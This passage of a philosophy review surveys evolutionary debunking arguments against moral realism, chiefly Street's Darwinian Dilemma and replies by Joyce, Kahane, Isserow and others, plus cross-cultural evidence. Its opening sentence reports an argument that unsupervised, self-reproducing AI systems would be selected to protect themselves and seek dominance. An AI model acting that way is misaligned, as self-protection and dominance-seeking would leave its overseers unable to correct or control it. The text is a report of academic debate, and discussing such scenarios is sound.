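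Both sides agree that selection would favour selfish AI systems, which protected themselves and sought dominance, if AI systems reproduced without human supervision and competed with one another for resources over many generations. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral. They add that selection might not be blind even without human control, because highly intelligent systems might plan their own evolution.

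### Which civilisations will dominate?

The grabby values thesis assumes that some civilisations will expand across space, and concerns what they will want. In *The future of intelligence in the Universe*, Friederich and Wenmackers (2023) question whether anyone can be confident that such civilisations will take over. They are replying to Hanson and colleagues (2021), who argued that civilisations that expand rapidly, last a long time and drastically change the regions they control will soon, by cosmic standards, dominate the universe. New civilisations could not arise in those regions, and eventually there would be nowhere else for them to arise. It would therefore be unsurprising that humans have appeared so early in the period when the universe can support life.

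Friederich and Wenmackers compare this reasoning to the Doomsday argument, which infers from humans' early place among all the people who might ever live that humanity will probably end soon. Both arguments involve comparing how likely our position would be under rival hypotheses, but the conclusion also depends on how likely those hypotheses were to begin with. Suppose our early arrival is a thousand times more likely if expanding civilisations will take over than if they won't. If the odds against a takeover started at a million to one, they are still a thousand to one after accounting for our early arrival.

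The starting odds are very hard to set. Someone setting them would have to know the history of the stars and planets without knowing when she herself lived, and nobody has ever been in that position. A small change in what she knows can also reverse the argument. Suppose she didn't know whether she belonged to an expanding civilisation. If the hypothesis were true, most people who ever live would belong to one, so she would expect to belong to one too. Finding that she didn't would then count against the hypothesis.

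Friederich and Wenmackers also give reasons to think the hypothesis has a low prior probability. It combines at least five assumptions, and if each independently had a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 3 per cent. Interstellar travel may be impractical, or advanced civilisations may always destroy themselves. As with Papagiannis's argument, a few exceptions could change the outcome.

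Friederich and Wenmackers accept that selection favours any civilisations that expand fast and last long. But a civilisation could expand rapidly out of curiosity or self-defence, not only from a desire to transform the universe. An expanding civilisation that expects to meet others may also do best to leave few visible traces, because drastic changes could provoke a hostile response or ruin the chance of sharing a region. Friederich and Wenmackers admit that this is speculative, but they think the case for more conspicuous expanders is at least as speculative.

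## What is the Darwinian Dilemma?

Street's argument starts from past selection, whereas claims about space colonists and self-copying minds are predictions about future selection. If natural selection helped to shape the values of people now living, a moral realist has to explain why those values should match independent moral truths. Street thinks the realist has only two possible answers, and that neither is acceptable.

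Her target is realism about value in general. That includes claims about what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, as well as claims about right and wrong. The argument has seven steps:

1. Natural selection has had a very large influence on which evaluative judgements people make.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to independent evaluative truths or that it has some relation to them.
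3. If there is no relation, most of our evaluative judgements are probably mistaken, and reflection can't put them right.
4. It is implausible that most of our evaluative judgements are mistaken.
5. If there is a relation, it must be that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the independent truths.
6. That is a poor scientific explanation of our judgements, because a better one makes no mention of such truths.
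7. So realists can't give an acceptable account of how selection relates to evaluative truth, and we should reject realism.

Steps 3 and 4 deal with one option, or "horn", of the dilemma, and steps 5 and 6 deal with the other.

Step 3 follows a familiar pattern, which Kahane (2011) sets out in general terms in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. If a juror decides whether a defendant is guilty by flipping a coin, her belief is unjustified, because the coin has no connection with the facts. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the coin. Kahane stresses that such an argument can remove the justification for a belief but can't show that the belief is false, just as the defendant may be guilty whatever the coin shows. Street goes beyond debunking, because she thinks the sceptical result is so hard to believe that it counts against the realism that led to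 it.

She makes all this conditional on a rough evolutionary story. She is sceptical about the details but thinks the outline is secure enough that its philosophical consequences are worth working out.

### How selection could have shaped values

Some values greatly reduce reproductive success. A creature that saw danger as a reason to go ahead, and kinship as a reason to attack, would walk off cliffs, seek out predators and harm its own young, leaving few descendants to share its values. (This assumes that creatures tend to act on their values, as Street acknowledges.) We should therefore expect selection to have favoured some values over others for as long as our ancestors had any.

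Street tests this expectation by listing six judgements that people make in very many times and places, and then reversing each one.

| Common judgement | Its reversal |
|---|---|
| If something would help me survive, that is a reason to do it | That is a reason not to do it |
| If something would benefit my family, that is a reason to do it | That is a reason not to do it |
| We owe more to our own children than to strangers | We owe more to strangers than to our own children |
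| If someone has treated me well, I have reason to treat her well | I have reason to harm her |
| Altruistic people deserve admiration and reward | They deserve dislike and punishment |
| If someone has deliberately harmed me, I have reason to shun or punish her | I have reason to seek her company and reward her |

Nothing in the right-hand column is contradictory, and we can at least imagine a society whose members believed all of it. If reversals like these were our most widespread convictions, that would be strong evidence that selection had little effect on human values. But our most widespread convictions are like those on the left. Selection explains the first directly, kin selection explains the two about family, and reciprocal altruism (the exchange of favours over time) explains the other three.

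Chimpanzees provide further evidence. They share food, groom one another and support each other's position in the group, and they seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have helped them. Street acknowledges that scientists need to make such claims more precise and test them. But if our closest relatives have crude versions of our values, it is less likely that those values come from human culture alone.

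As Street sees it, selection acted on the wordless "basic evaluative tendencies" that humans share with other animals, and these influenced what people judged once they could reflect and speak. Selection can't have acted on moral judgements in their present form, because our ancestors cared for their young long before anyone could say that parents ought to. Its influence on those judgements is indirect and leaves room for many other influences. Culture can make people's judgements very different from their inclinations, and a person can notice an inclination and decide to resist it. Street even thinks it likely that selection favoured flexible values above all.

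Her argument therefore needs only the claim that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been different too, in roughly corresponding ways. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men would often feel that the situation called for killing another man's infants, and the mothers would hold no lasting grudge. If we were more like bonobos, we might feel that all sorts of occasions called for sex with all sorts of partners. If we were more like social insects, each of us might value our own survival only as far as it served the community. It is hard to believe that moral philosophers in those societies would have reached the same conclusions as ours.

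Darwin had used a similar example in 1871. He wrote that if people lived under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers".

### If selection has nothing to do with moral truth

Suppose a realist says that selection and moral truth are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The wind may blow somebody to Bermuda, but a sailor who had drifted for weeks would have no reason to think she was there. In the same way, selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever values helped them reproduce, and it would be pure luck if those values were also true.

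If selection shaped our values without regard to moral truth, we would need a lot of luck for them to match it. Someone who answered twenty yes-or-no moral questions by tossing a coin would get at least 15 right only about 2 per cent of the time. Street thinks the real odds are much worse, because the range of possible values is enormous. The comparison is loose, since many realists hold that basic moral truths could not have been different, and it isn't obvious how to assign odds to matching truths of that kind. But even if moral truths are necessary, someone whose way of forming beliefs has no connection with them would still need luck to get them right.

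A natural reply is that people have argued about ethics for thousands of years, and perhaps reasoning has let them correct evolution's influence on their values. Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value, but she denies that it could bring them closer to independent truths if they began with the wrong values. People can only judge one of their values by relying on others. They may give up a prejudice because it conflicts with their belief in fairness, but that belief has a causal history too, and they can't assess all their values at once without relying on any of them. On this horn of the dilemma, the values they use as tests are as contaminated as the ones they are testing.

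Checking beliefs against one another improves a set of beliefs that is mostly right but makes a mostly wrong set worse. Suppose three independent considerations bear on each moral question, and a thinker accepts the answer that at least two of them support. If each consideration supports the right answer 60 per cent of the time, she will be right about 65 per cent of the time, but if each does so only 40 per cent of the time, she will be right about 35 per cent of the time. Street uses this difference between starting points to answer the worry that her argument would also discredit science. Scientists also test beliefs against other beliefs, but we have no reason to think that most of their starting beliefs were wrong.

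The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this reply to the compass argument assumes what it needs to prove. The tools of reflection are contaminated only if selection has shaped nearly all our values, including those we reached by reasoning. A realist who thinks people have sometimes recognised moral truths by thinking hard won't grant that. The objection applies to Darwin's bees too. If they became rational, some of them might ask whether they really had good reason to kill their brothers. This seems a fair complaint about the order of the argument. The sceptical result requires that selection's influence was nearly complete, whereas the counterfactual about lions and bonobos requires only that it was large.

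### If selection and moral truth are connected

Street thinks a realist does better to say that there is a connection between the values selection favoured and the values that are correct. Most of us believe that many of our values are correct, and selection pushed us towards many of the same values. It would be odd if nothing explained the overlap.

The obvious explanation, which she calls the tracking account, is that our ancestors benefited from perceiving evaluative truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to her that selection may have favoured humans who could respond to reasons, much as it favoured faster cheetahs and giraffes with longer necks. On this view, parents who could see that they ought to protect their children had an advantage over parents who couldn't.

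Street's alternative is the adaptive link account. A person who touches a hot pan pulls her hand away before she has time to think, and a Venus flytrap snaps shut when an insect lands on it. In both cases selection has linked a circumstance to a useful response. She thinks evaluative judgements do the same job more flexibly. If Ann has helped Beth, and Beth feels that this counts in favour of helping Ann, then Beth will probably help Ann, and each will have a useful ally. On her account, such judgements spread because of what they made people do, and they would have had that effect whether or not they were true.

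On this account, our ancestors still needed to perceive facts. Beth can't return a favour unless she notices who did her one. Street distinguishes noticing a circumstance, which is a matter of ordinary factual belief, from treating it as a reason to respond in a certain way. Selection favoured accuracy in noticing circumstances, but it favoured whichever ways of responding to them left more descendants.

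The two accounts are rival scientific hypotheses, so Street compares them by scientific standards. The adaptive link account is simpler. Both accounts accept that parents who cared for their children left more surviving offspring, but the tracking account adds that these parents perceived independent truths. Those truths seem unnecessary to the explanation, because even if parents had no duty to care for their children, those who felt that they did would still have fed and protected them, and would still have had more grandchildren.

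The adaptive link account is also clearer about how the advantage arose. Many truths are useless to the creatures that might know them. Most animals, for example, would gain nothing by detecting very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the organs for doing so would use up energy. So saying that our ancestors benefited from grasping moral truths because they were true doesn't explain the advantage. Non-naturalists have particular difficulty explaining it, because the moral facts they believe in can't physically affect anyone. Naturalists are better placed, since natural facts can affect survival, though Street argues that the dilemma returns when they try to establish which natural facts are the moral ones.

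The most important difference between the accounts is how much they explain. Human values look like a jumble, because some concern ourselves, some our families, and others strangers or animals. On the adaptive link account, all of these values would have led our ancestors to respond to their circumstances in ways that helped them reproduce. The account also explains why hardly anyone thinks that plants matter more than people, or that purple objects are a reason to scream, since anyone who lived by such values would have gained nothing from them or come to harm. A defender of tracking can say only that these judgements are false, which doesn't explain why we think so. She also has to explain why the independent truths so often coincide with what would have been useful to believe anyway.

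### Bias against outsiders

The two accounts differ most clearly over a tendency that many people now reject. Humans readily treat someone's membership of another group as a reason to care less about her. The adaptive link account easily explains this, because our ancestors' own groups contained most of their relatives and most of the people likely to help them in return. Suppose that a person loses 1 unit by helping someone and gains 3 if the favour is returned, and that 60 per cent of insiders return favours but only 10 per cent of outsiders do. On average, she gains 0.8 units by helping an insider and loses 0.7 by helping an outsider. Anyone who felt that outsiders deserved less would have done well, whether or not outsiders really did deserve less.

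On the tracking account, people would have this tendency because outsiders really do deserve worse treatment, and our ancestors benefited from recognising this. Few realists would want to say that. They could instead say that this tendency is an error, while our concern for our children is a genuine perception of a moral truth. But then they need another explanation for the error, and the obvious one is that it was useful. If they accept that explanation for one deep and widespread tendency, they need a reason not to accept it for the rest.

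A realist might reply that we have perceived the truth of the corrected judgement, that belonging to another group is no reason for worse treatment. Street answers that the adaptive link account allows for corrections too. People can reject one inherited tendency because it conflicts with other things they value. For example, someone who resents being treated badly by strangers, and who thinks similar cases should be treated alike, already has a reason to give up her own bias.

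A realist can also fairly point out that a faculty may track the truth imperfectly. Eyesight is reliable even though it produces illusions. But scientists can explain many illusions by describing how the eye normally gathers information about real objects. A realist would need a similar account of how our ancestors normally detected moral truths and why the method failed when it came to outsiders.

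### Why tracking is the realist's only option

Street argues that if tracking fails, realism leaves no other way to connect selection with moral truth. Realists hold that our attitudes don't make moral judgements true. So if our attitudes agree with the moral truths, either the truths influenced how the attitudes evolved, in which case selection tracked them, or selection had nothing to do with the truths and the agreement is a coincidence.

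The only other way to connect the two is to say that moral truths depend on our attitudes. Street thinks this is correct, but a realist can't accept it, because realism is the view that moral truths don't depend on our attitudes.

This step needs more support than the comparison between the two accounts, because it rules out explanations that nobody has yet proposed. To defeat it, a realist would have to describe something that led selection towards true values even though no ancestor benefited from perceiving that they were true. Enoch and several other realists have tried to do this.

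### Why beliefs about fires and predators escape

A belief is not unjustified simply because our ancestors found it useful. For example, it was useful for them to believe that there was a fire in front of them when there was one. If the dilemma applied to such beliefs, it would discredit eyesight as well as ethics, and also the theory of evolution, which relies on observation.

Street answers that the tracking account best explains our ability to detect fires, predators and cliffs. Believing there was a fire helped our ancestors because there was one, and it might have burned them. If there had been no fire, they would have run away for nothing and perhaps left food behind. The belief's usefulness depended on its truth. The same seems to hold for simple arithmetic. When two lions go into a thicket and one comes out, believing that one is still inside is useful because it's correct.

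Moral beliefs fail this test if the adaptive link account is right. Any explanation of why it was useful to fear predators has to mention predators, but we can explain why it was useful to feel bound to one's children without mentioning any obligation.

Street thinks that her dilemma also applies to realism about reasons for belief, although she doesn't argue for this in the 2006 paper. Extending the dilemma this way might seem to undermine the argument itself, which relies on scientific standards such as simplicity to choose between the two accounts. Kahane mentions that a debunking argument applied to the norms of belief might defeat itself. The danger is greater for someone who ends up a sceptic than for Street, who could say that the standards of good reasoning also depend on our attitudes, and go on using them.

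### Could moral insight be a byproduct?

People can do astrophysics even though selection never favoured that ability. They acquired it by putting other abilities, which selection had favoured, to new uses. The ability to perceive moral truths may likewise be a side effect of some other capacity that helped our ancestors reproduce.

Street replies by applying the same dilemma to the other capacity. If that capacity evolved for reasons that had nothing to do with moral truth, it is a remarkable fluke that it also equips people to perceive moral truths. She thinks this is about as likely as the human eye, in its present form, having appeared as a side effect of selection for something unrelated. Evolution produces many side effects, but they tend to be simple, and an ability to detect a special class of truths is presumably complex.

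Suppose instead that the other capacity already included a basic grasp of moral truths, which people later refined. This would make ethics more like astrophysics, which presumably grew out of a basic ability to discover how physical things behave. But then the realist has to explain where that basic grasp came from. If selection favoured it because it was accurate, she has returned to the tracking account. She also returns to it if she suggests that a faint moral sense first appeared by chance and that selection then improved it. The first light-sensitive cells may well have arisen by chance, but selection turned them into eyes because seeing was useful.

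The comparison with the eye assumes that perceiving moral truths requires a specialised faculty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a realist can reject this assumption. Perhaps people discover moral truths by combining their general ability to reason with an evolved ability to think in terms of what one ought to do. Philosophers seem to reason about what is possible and necessary without having evolved a special faculty for it.

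The byproduct proposal is better than an unexplained moral sense. It removes much of the fluke, but not all of it, because reasoning needs premises. Someone who already believes that suffering is bad wherever it occurs can work out that she should help a distant stranger, but she can't derive that belief from logic alone, so a sceptic will ask where it came from. An astrophysicist with wrong premises may discover the error when a planet isn't where she predicted, but it is much less clear what would reveal a wrong premise in ethics. The proposal therefore succeeds only if reason can supply some evaluative premises as well as draw out their consequences.

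### Does the argument need Darwin?

Street ends by saying that her dilemma isn't distinctly Darwinian. If historians could explain all of a society's values by its rice farming, a realist would again have to say whether growing rice leads people towards moral truths, away from them or in some unrelated direction. Any causal explanation of our values would raise the same dilemma, provided that the cause had enough influence to make scepticism a real threat and explained our values better than their truth does.

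*Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* (2018) reports that Enoch sees nothing essentially Darwinian in the dilemma and that Joyce has called the evolutionary part of such arguments "strictly, dispensable", but the paper argues that the empirical details still matter.

If Street is right, realists can't defeat the argument just by criticising evolutionary psychology. Some of our values may have spread through genetic drift (random changes in how common genes are), but Kahane points out that this would make things worse for realists, because a random process is even more like flipping a coin than selection is. Realists would gain more by showing that the truth of some moral beliefs helps to explain why people hold them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks human trafficking is wrong because it causes terrible suffering and violates its victims'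 dignity. If those features do make trafficking wrong, and she believes it is wrong because she has recognised them, a complete explanation of her belief includes a moral truth.

Street would answer that the woman noticed the suffering and had attitudes that made her condemn it, and that adding the word "truth" doesn't improve this explanation. Biology alone can't decide between these descriptions, since both sides can accept the same facts about the suffering and how she came to care. But Darwin's theory still matters to the argument, because without it, it would be much harder to explain why the same basic values turn up in so many unconnected societies, and a realist could more easily say that people everywhere had noticed the same moral truths.

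### Ruse and Wilson's earlier version

Twenty years before Street's paper, the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson used many of the same ideas in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (Ruse and Wilson 1986). They argued that people cooperate better when their genes deceive them into believing in an objective morality that binds everyone. An intelligent alien species, in their example, might regard cannibalism and incest as highly moral and be as sure of its morality as we are of ours.

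Their best-documented case is the avoidance of incest between brothers and sisters. Children of such unions are more likely to die young or have serious disorders, but many societies that condemn incest know little about this. Children who live very close together before the age of about six rarely feel strong sexual attraction to each other later. This is true even of unrelated children, such as those from different families who grew up together on Israeli kibbutzim. The aversion is a response to early closeness, a cue that usually goes with being siblings. This fits the adaptive link account well, since the cue produces the aversion even where the biological danger is absent.

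Ruse and Wilson also anticipated both horns of the dilemma. The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested that our evolved moral beliefs might correspond to external moral truths. Ruse and Wilson replied that evolution makes such truths redundant, because we would think about right and wrong the same way even if there were none. They added that if external truths did exist, we would have no reason to expect our beliefs to match them, and for all we know cannibalism might be a duty.

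Ruse and Wilson conclude that there are no objective moral principles, which goes further than their argument supports. If we can explain why people believe something without assuming that it's true, the belief loses only one kind of support. To conclude that there are no such principles, they need the further premise that we should reject anything that plays no part in explaining our beliefs. Street argues instead that realism would make us sceptics about nearly everything we value. She doesn't infer that there are no independent truths from the fact that we can explain our beliefs without them.

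### Joyce's conclusion and Street's

Joyce published his own evolutionary argument the same year as Street. He asks us to imagine a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo, and another that makes them believe he lost. Someone who discovers that she has swallowed one of these pills should stop trusting her belief about the battle, because she no longer has any grounds for it, even though she hasn't learned that it is false. Joyce thinks that learning how our moral sense evolved should affect us in the same way. We can explain why people believe in moral obligations without supposing that there are any, much as we can explain why people once believed in witches.

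Koon (2021) writes in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* that Joyce and Street both argue that our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified if moral realism is true. Joyce accepts that the beliefs lack justification, while Street thinks it absurd that we should be so badly wrong and concludes that realism is false. A person who follows Joyce should therefore stop being confident that cruelty is wrong, whereas one who follows Street can stay confident but has to change her view of what makes it wrong.

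Kahane traces the disagreement to what the two philosophers think moral language means. According to Joyce, people who call something wrong mean that it is wrong whatever anyone's attitudes are. If that is part of what the word means, Street can't defend moral beliefs by making moral truth depend on attitudes, because she would be using "wrong" to mean something else. Street treats realism as a theory about value that has to fit with everything else we believe, so she can reject it if its consequences are incredible.

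They also differ about how much is at risk. Joyce's scepticism covers only morality. It leaves people with reasons that come from their own wants, and he thinks these could justify keeping moral talk as a useful fiction. Someone might go on saying that theft is wrong, without believing it, because the habit helps her resist temptation and get on with her neighbours. Street's realist opponents think that all reasons, including reasons of self-interest, are independent of attitudes. If they became sceptics, they couldn't justify even the fiction, because they wouldn't be justified in believing they had reason to do anything.

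Joyce has since argued for the stronger claim that there are no moral facts. According to Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, Joyce's book *Morality: From Error to Fiction* gives three independent arguments for this claim, and only one is about the unreliability of moral intuitions. Jaquet finds none of the three persuasive.

Kahane describes a bleaker position than either Street's or Joyce's. Suppose Joyce is right that realism is built into the meaning of moral words, and Street's opponents are right that it is built into all talk of value and reasons. Then we can't avoid scepticism by adopting another theory of value, as Street does, or by relying on our own wants, as Joyce does. If the rest of the evolutionary argument also works, nobody is justified in any judgement about what matters, including the judgement that this would be bad.

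## How far has evolution really shaped human values?

Most of Street's critics accept her evolutionary story and dispute what follows from it, but a smaller group has asked whether the story is true. The answer depends on what evolution is supposed to have shaped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is uncontroversial that some evolutionary process produced the general human capacity to make judgements about how to behave, since humans are evolved creatures. But the capacity could be a side effect of something else, and evolution could have produced it without determining which judgements people make. Street's argument is about the content of those judgements, whereas Joyce's is about the capacity to make them.

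### Did selection produce a moral sense?

Joyce hypothesises that selection favoured the capacity for moral judgement because it strengthened people's resolve not to cheat. Cooperation benefits people in the long run, but cheating often brings immediate gains. In his view, someone who thinks cheating is forbidden is more likely to resist the temptation than someone who thinks it is merely unwise.

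*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, which examines Joyce's and Street's hypotheses, objects that this reasoning applies to more than morality. Our ancestors also had to resist temptation when they stored food for the winter, and feeling that they really ought to keep gathering would have helped them. So selection should have given them a sense of what was prudent, and of what the evidence supported, for the same reason. This is a problem for Joyce because his debunking argument would then threaten prudence, which he relies on when he recommends moral talk as a useful fiction, and the standards of evidence that support his own theory.

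Joyce also cites research by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who found that American children distinguish moral rules from conventions by about the age of three. Later studies have made this look less universal. In one, Indians treated many matters of food and clothing as moral, while Americans treated them as conventional. In another, Brazilians condemned a man who had sex with a dead chicken before cooking it, while Americans found him merely disgusting and odd. Some researchers found that the distinction didn't appear until the late teens. Brain imaging hasn't revealed any region that is active in all moral judgements and only in moral judgements, though this is weaker evidence against Joyce, because selection often adapts old structures to new uses. The Brazilian finding is a bigger problem for him, since it's hard to see how condemning such private behaviour would stop anyone from cheating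 a partner.

Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, doubts that moral judgement had to evolve for people to cooperate. Guilt can keep a hunter from betraying his partner, and a tendency to blush can show others that he would feel guilty. Joyce holds that moral judgement requires language, and people who share information by talking must already cooperate a good deal. The problem of cooperation was therefore partly solved before anyone could make a moral judgement.

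### Did selection shape what people value?

The case against Street begins with the fact that moral attitudes can change far too fast for genetic evolution to explain. Attitudes to slavery and to women's place in society have changed enormously within a few centuries, and attitudes to gay people within a few decades. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* reports that most researchers in the relevant fields think culture determines most of the content of moral norms. This is strong evidence that genes don't fix people's moral opinions, but Street never claimed they do. The evidence against her own view is weaker, because parents can go on putting their own children first even in a society that abolishes slavery within a generation.

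The paper also suggests that Street picked convenient examples. Many people believe that racism is deplorable and that we should protect the interests of future generations, although neither belief has an obvious reproductive advantage. Other beliefs, such as the belief that a man may kill his stepchildren, would have helped our ancestors pass on their genes but are rare. Street can answer that culture and reflection have led people away from their inherited tendencies. But if she attributes every reproductively useful value to selection and all others to culture, no list of values could be evidence against her view.

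Street's appeal to kin selection and reciprocal altruism also has gaps. Hamilton's rule sometimes predicts conflict between parents and children instead of devotion, depending on how much each stands to gain or lose. Models of reciprocity usually involve pairs of identical agents, so they leave out the hierarchies and larger groups that matter in moral life. And all these models explain behaviour, whereas Street wants to explain what people value. An animal might feed its young out of love, habit or irritation at their noise. This last gap doesn't undermine her argument, because selection for a behaviour is also selection for whatever motives reliably produce it, even if the models can't identify them.

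The most important dispute is about whether any moral rules are universal and, if so, whether evolution explains them. Nearly every society prohibits incest, but societies disagree about which relatives count, and some researchers now question the kibbutz evidence that Ruse and Wilson relied on. Probably every society restricts violence, but some permit it against outsiders, and others against women or disabled people within the group. Even if every society prohibited indiscriminate harm, the rule might be what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a "good trick", a solution that intelligent creatures are likely to find for themselves. For example, people everywhere may cover their heads in strong sun, and this can be explained without a gene for wearing hats.

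These objections seriously weaken the claim that natural selection directly produced most of the moral beliefs people now hold, but they do much less damage to Street's more modest claim about lions and bonobos, which she says is all she needs. The evidence about slavery, incest and chickens doesn't make it likely that rational lions would share our views on infanticide. However, the objections still weaken the first horn of her dilemma, which needs more than the modest claim.

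### Which history does a debunker need?

Isserow explains that an evolutionary history of morality debunks it only if that history leaves no suitable connection between moral truths and the faculties people use to judge them. Selection for useful attitudes would meet this condition.

The biologist Francisco Ayala thinks moral judgement is a by-product of three abilities: anticipating consequences, judging some things more desirable than others, and choosing between actions. Making tools requires foresight, for example, so selection could have favoured foresight without favouring any moral opinion. Isserow counts this as a history that a realist could accept. That may be too generous, because the second ability is already an ability to value things, and Street can ask again where those values came from.

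Isserow doubts that anyone can tell which kind of history is true. Lewontin argued that we lack the evidence about past environments and genetic differences needed to reconstruct how human thought evolved. This is a problem for Joyce and Street, but Isserow thinks it may be a problem for moral knowledge too. She imagines a woman in an experiment who takes a pill that may be a placebo or may be a drug that gives people beliefs about colours unrelated to the colours in front of them. The woman then looks at a square and judges it to be yellow. Even if she took the placebo, she doesn't seem to know that the square is yellow while she has no idea which pill she took. If we have no idea whether our moral faculties evolved in a way that would debunk our moral beliefs, we may be in her position.

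The argument ingeniously turns ignorance of the past into a reason for doubt. But Lewontin's pessimism applies to human thinking in general. If not knowing how an ability evolved is enough to undermine it, Isserow's argument may also undermine the abstract reasoning it relies on. She needs a reason to take seriously the possibility of a debunking history for morality in particular, and the best one available is probably a rough version of Street's account.

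### What if selection favoured flexibility?

In an endnote, Street writes that humans were probably "selected above all else to be extremely flexible" in their evaluative judgements. She means that people can acquire and adjust values to suit their conditions. She claims that we have strong predispositions only on a few core matters, such as survival, the treatment of offspring and dealings with people who help or harm us. Isserow complains that Street's comparison of value judgements with a flytrap makes them sound rigid, when some cultures emphasise individual rights and others duties to the community. The endnote largely answers this complaint, but it also makes Street's premise more modest than the phrase "thoroughly saturated" in her main text suggests.

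Whether flexibility weakens her premise depends on how people learn their values. Suppose selection made children inclined to copy whoever is richest. In a society where raiders are rich, children will learn to admire raiding. Selection favoured the rule by which they acquired this value, though not the value itself, and the rule responds to wealth whether or not raiding is wrong. The dilemma then applies to how people learn values instead of to the values themselves. If children instead drop beliefs that conflict with the evidence or with each other, their learning might be sensitive to truth, much as it is in science. So a debunker who appeals to culture instead of genes still has to show that cultural learning is insensitive to moral truth.

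Even a slight inherited leaning can have a large effect on flexible learners. Suppose some parents favour their own children, while others think they should treat all children alike. Suppose also that in each generation, 4 per cent of people taught the impartial view switch to favouring their own children, and 1 per cent of people taught to favour their own children switch the other way. Whatever the starting mix, about 80 per cent of the population will eventually favour their own children. Anyone who studied a single generation would find that at least 96 per cent of those taught each view had kept it, and might conclude that upbringing explained everything.

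But weak, steady pressure from argument would have just as much effect. If moral arguments persuaded a further 6 per cent of partial people in each generation, partiality would settle at about 36 per cent instead. Inherited leanings and reasoning can therefore both shape flexible values, and only evidence about how people change their minds can show which matters more.

### Cooperative morals in sixty societies

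In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse present the largest body of evidence for shared values in this debate. They hold that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. From game theory they derived seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and predicted that people everywhere would consider all seven good. To test this, they searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's main regions, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Coders recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

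| Behaviour | Paragraphs that present it as good | Societies (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 |
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 17 | 9 |

Of 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. In seven other passages, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

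The absence of counterexamples is impressive, but the records don't show that every society holds all seven values. On average, they contain evidence of 4.4 per society. Some of the gaps probably reflect thin records, since societies with more paragraphs written about them also tended to show more of the values. Fairness is the least secure result. An independent coder at first agreed poorly with the researchers about it, because the coder counted sharing in general and the researchers counted only sharing that settled a dispute.

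The method also made positive results easier to obtain. Coders could count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a sign of approval, and these phrases already sound approving. The categories are broad too. Reciprocity includes both revenge and forgiving people who apologise, so a society devoted to feuds and one devoted to forgiveness could both count as valuing it. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in divine punishment, warns that databases of this kind suffer from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

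Critics of the study thought its theory left out much of morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom mentioned rules about sex and the treatment of the dead, and *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* adds that the theory neglects disgust. Curry and colleagues reply that people moralise disgust only when avoiding something helps solve a cooperative problem, such as stopping a corpse from infecting the neighbours. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban objected that moral rules can also be costly or self-serving. They cite an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other favoured an equal split as fairer.

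The study conflicts less than it seems to with the claim that moral universals are scarce, because the two mostly describe morality at different levels of detail. People in very different societies approve of returning favours, but when economists had people in many societies play games with real money, the offers they made and accepted varied widely. Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a value was present, but their impression was that societies ranked the same values differently, with some putting family above the group and others the reverse.

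Broad agreement is enough for Street's purposes, since her own six examples are just as broad. But the study can't show where the agreement came from. As Bloom pointed out, Curry and colleagues don't specify which parts of morality are innate, which are learned and which people work out for themselves. They predict that genes will account for some of the variation in each of the seven areas, but their study of 60 societies doesn't test this.

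### Traditions that people keep choosing

The anthropologist Manvir Singh describes how societies could come to resemble each other without copying one another or having genes for the resemblance. In *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold* (2025), he uses "super-attractor" for a complex tradition that develops in nearly all human societies, such as marriage, hero stories or shamanism. One survey of 47 cultures found that more than 90 per cent had shamans, who enter unusual states of mind to deal with spirits and offer services such as healing.

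Singh thinks such traditions develop mainly through "subjective selection", in which people invent, adopt and keep whatever seems to help them achieve their goals. A spear that seems good for killing deer probably works, but a rain ceremony may seem effective and be useless. People who badly need rain will choose the ceremony they find most convincing, so over many generations the ceremonies will become more convincing. Similarly, Singh thinks people spread the belief that gods or spirits punish wrongdoers because they expect it to keep their neighbours in line, whether or not it does. A popular rival theory is that this belief spread because it made groups more cooperative.

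In the switching model, a belief like this gains followers through conversion, even if its followers have no more children than anyone else and their communities do no better. Natural selection still plays a part, because it shaped people's basic goals and the ways they judge what works. Singh's account therefore gives Street some support, since creatures with very different goals would keep very different traditions. But on this account, natural selection influences particular moral rules only indirectly, while human choice shapes them much more directly.

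One reply to Singh is that he can explain why cultures converge but not why they sometimes make moral progress. People have extended moral standing to groups they gained little by protecting, and have given up cruel punishments they once thought useful. On this view, moral progress is a counter-attractor: it moves a group away from the arrangements that would best serve its interests. Empathy, reflection and institutions make it possible.

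A moral reform may last only while institutions support it and be reversed if they weaken, like a ball held partway up a slope. Or it may last without much support, like a ball that has crossed into another valley. Legal slavery has disappeared from every country, which looks more like the second case. Torture, however, returned in the twentieth century to several European states that had abolished it.

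### Dispositions that depend on conditions

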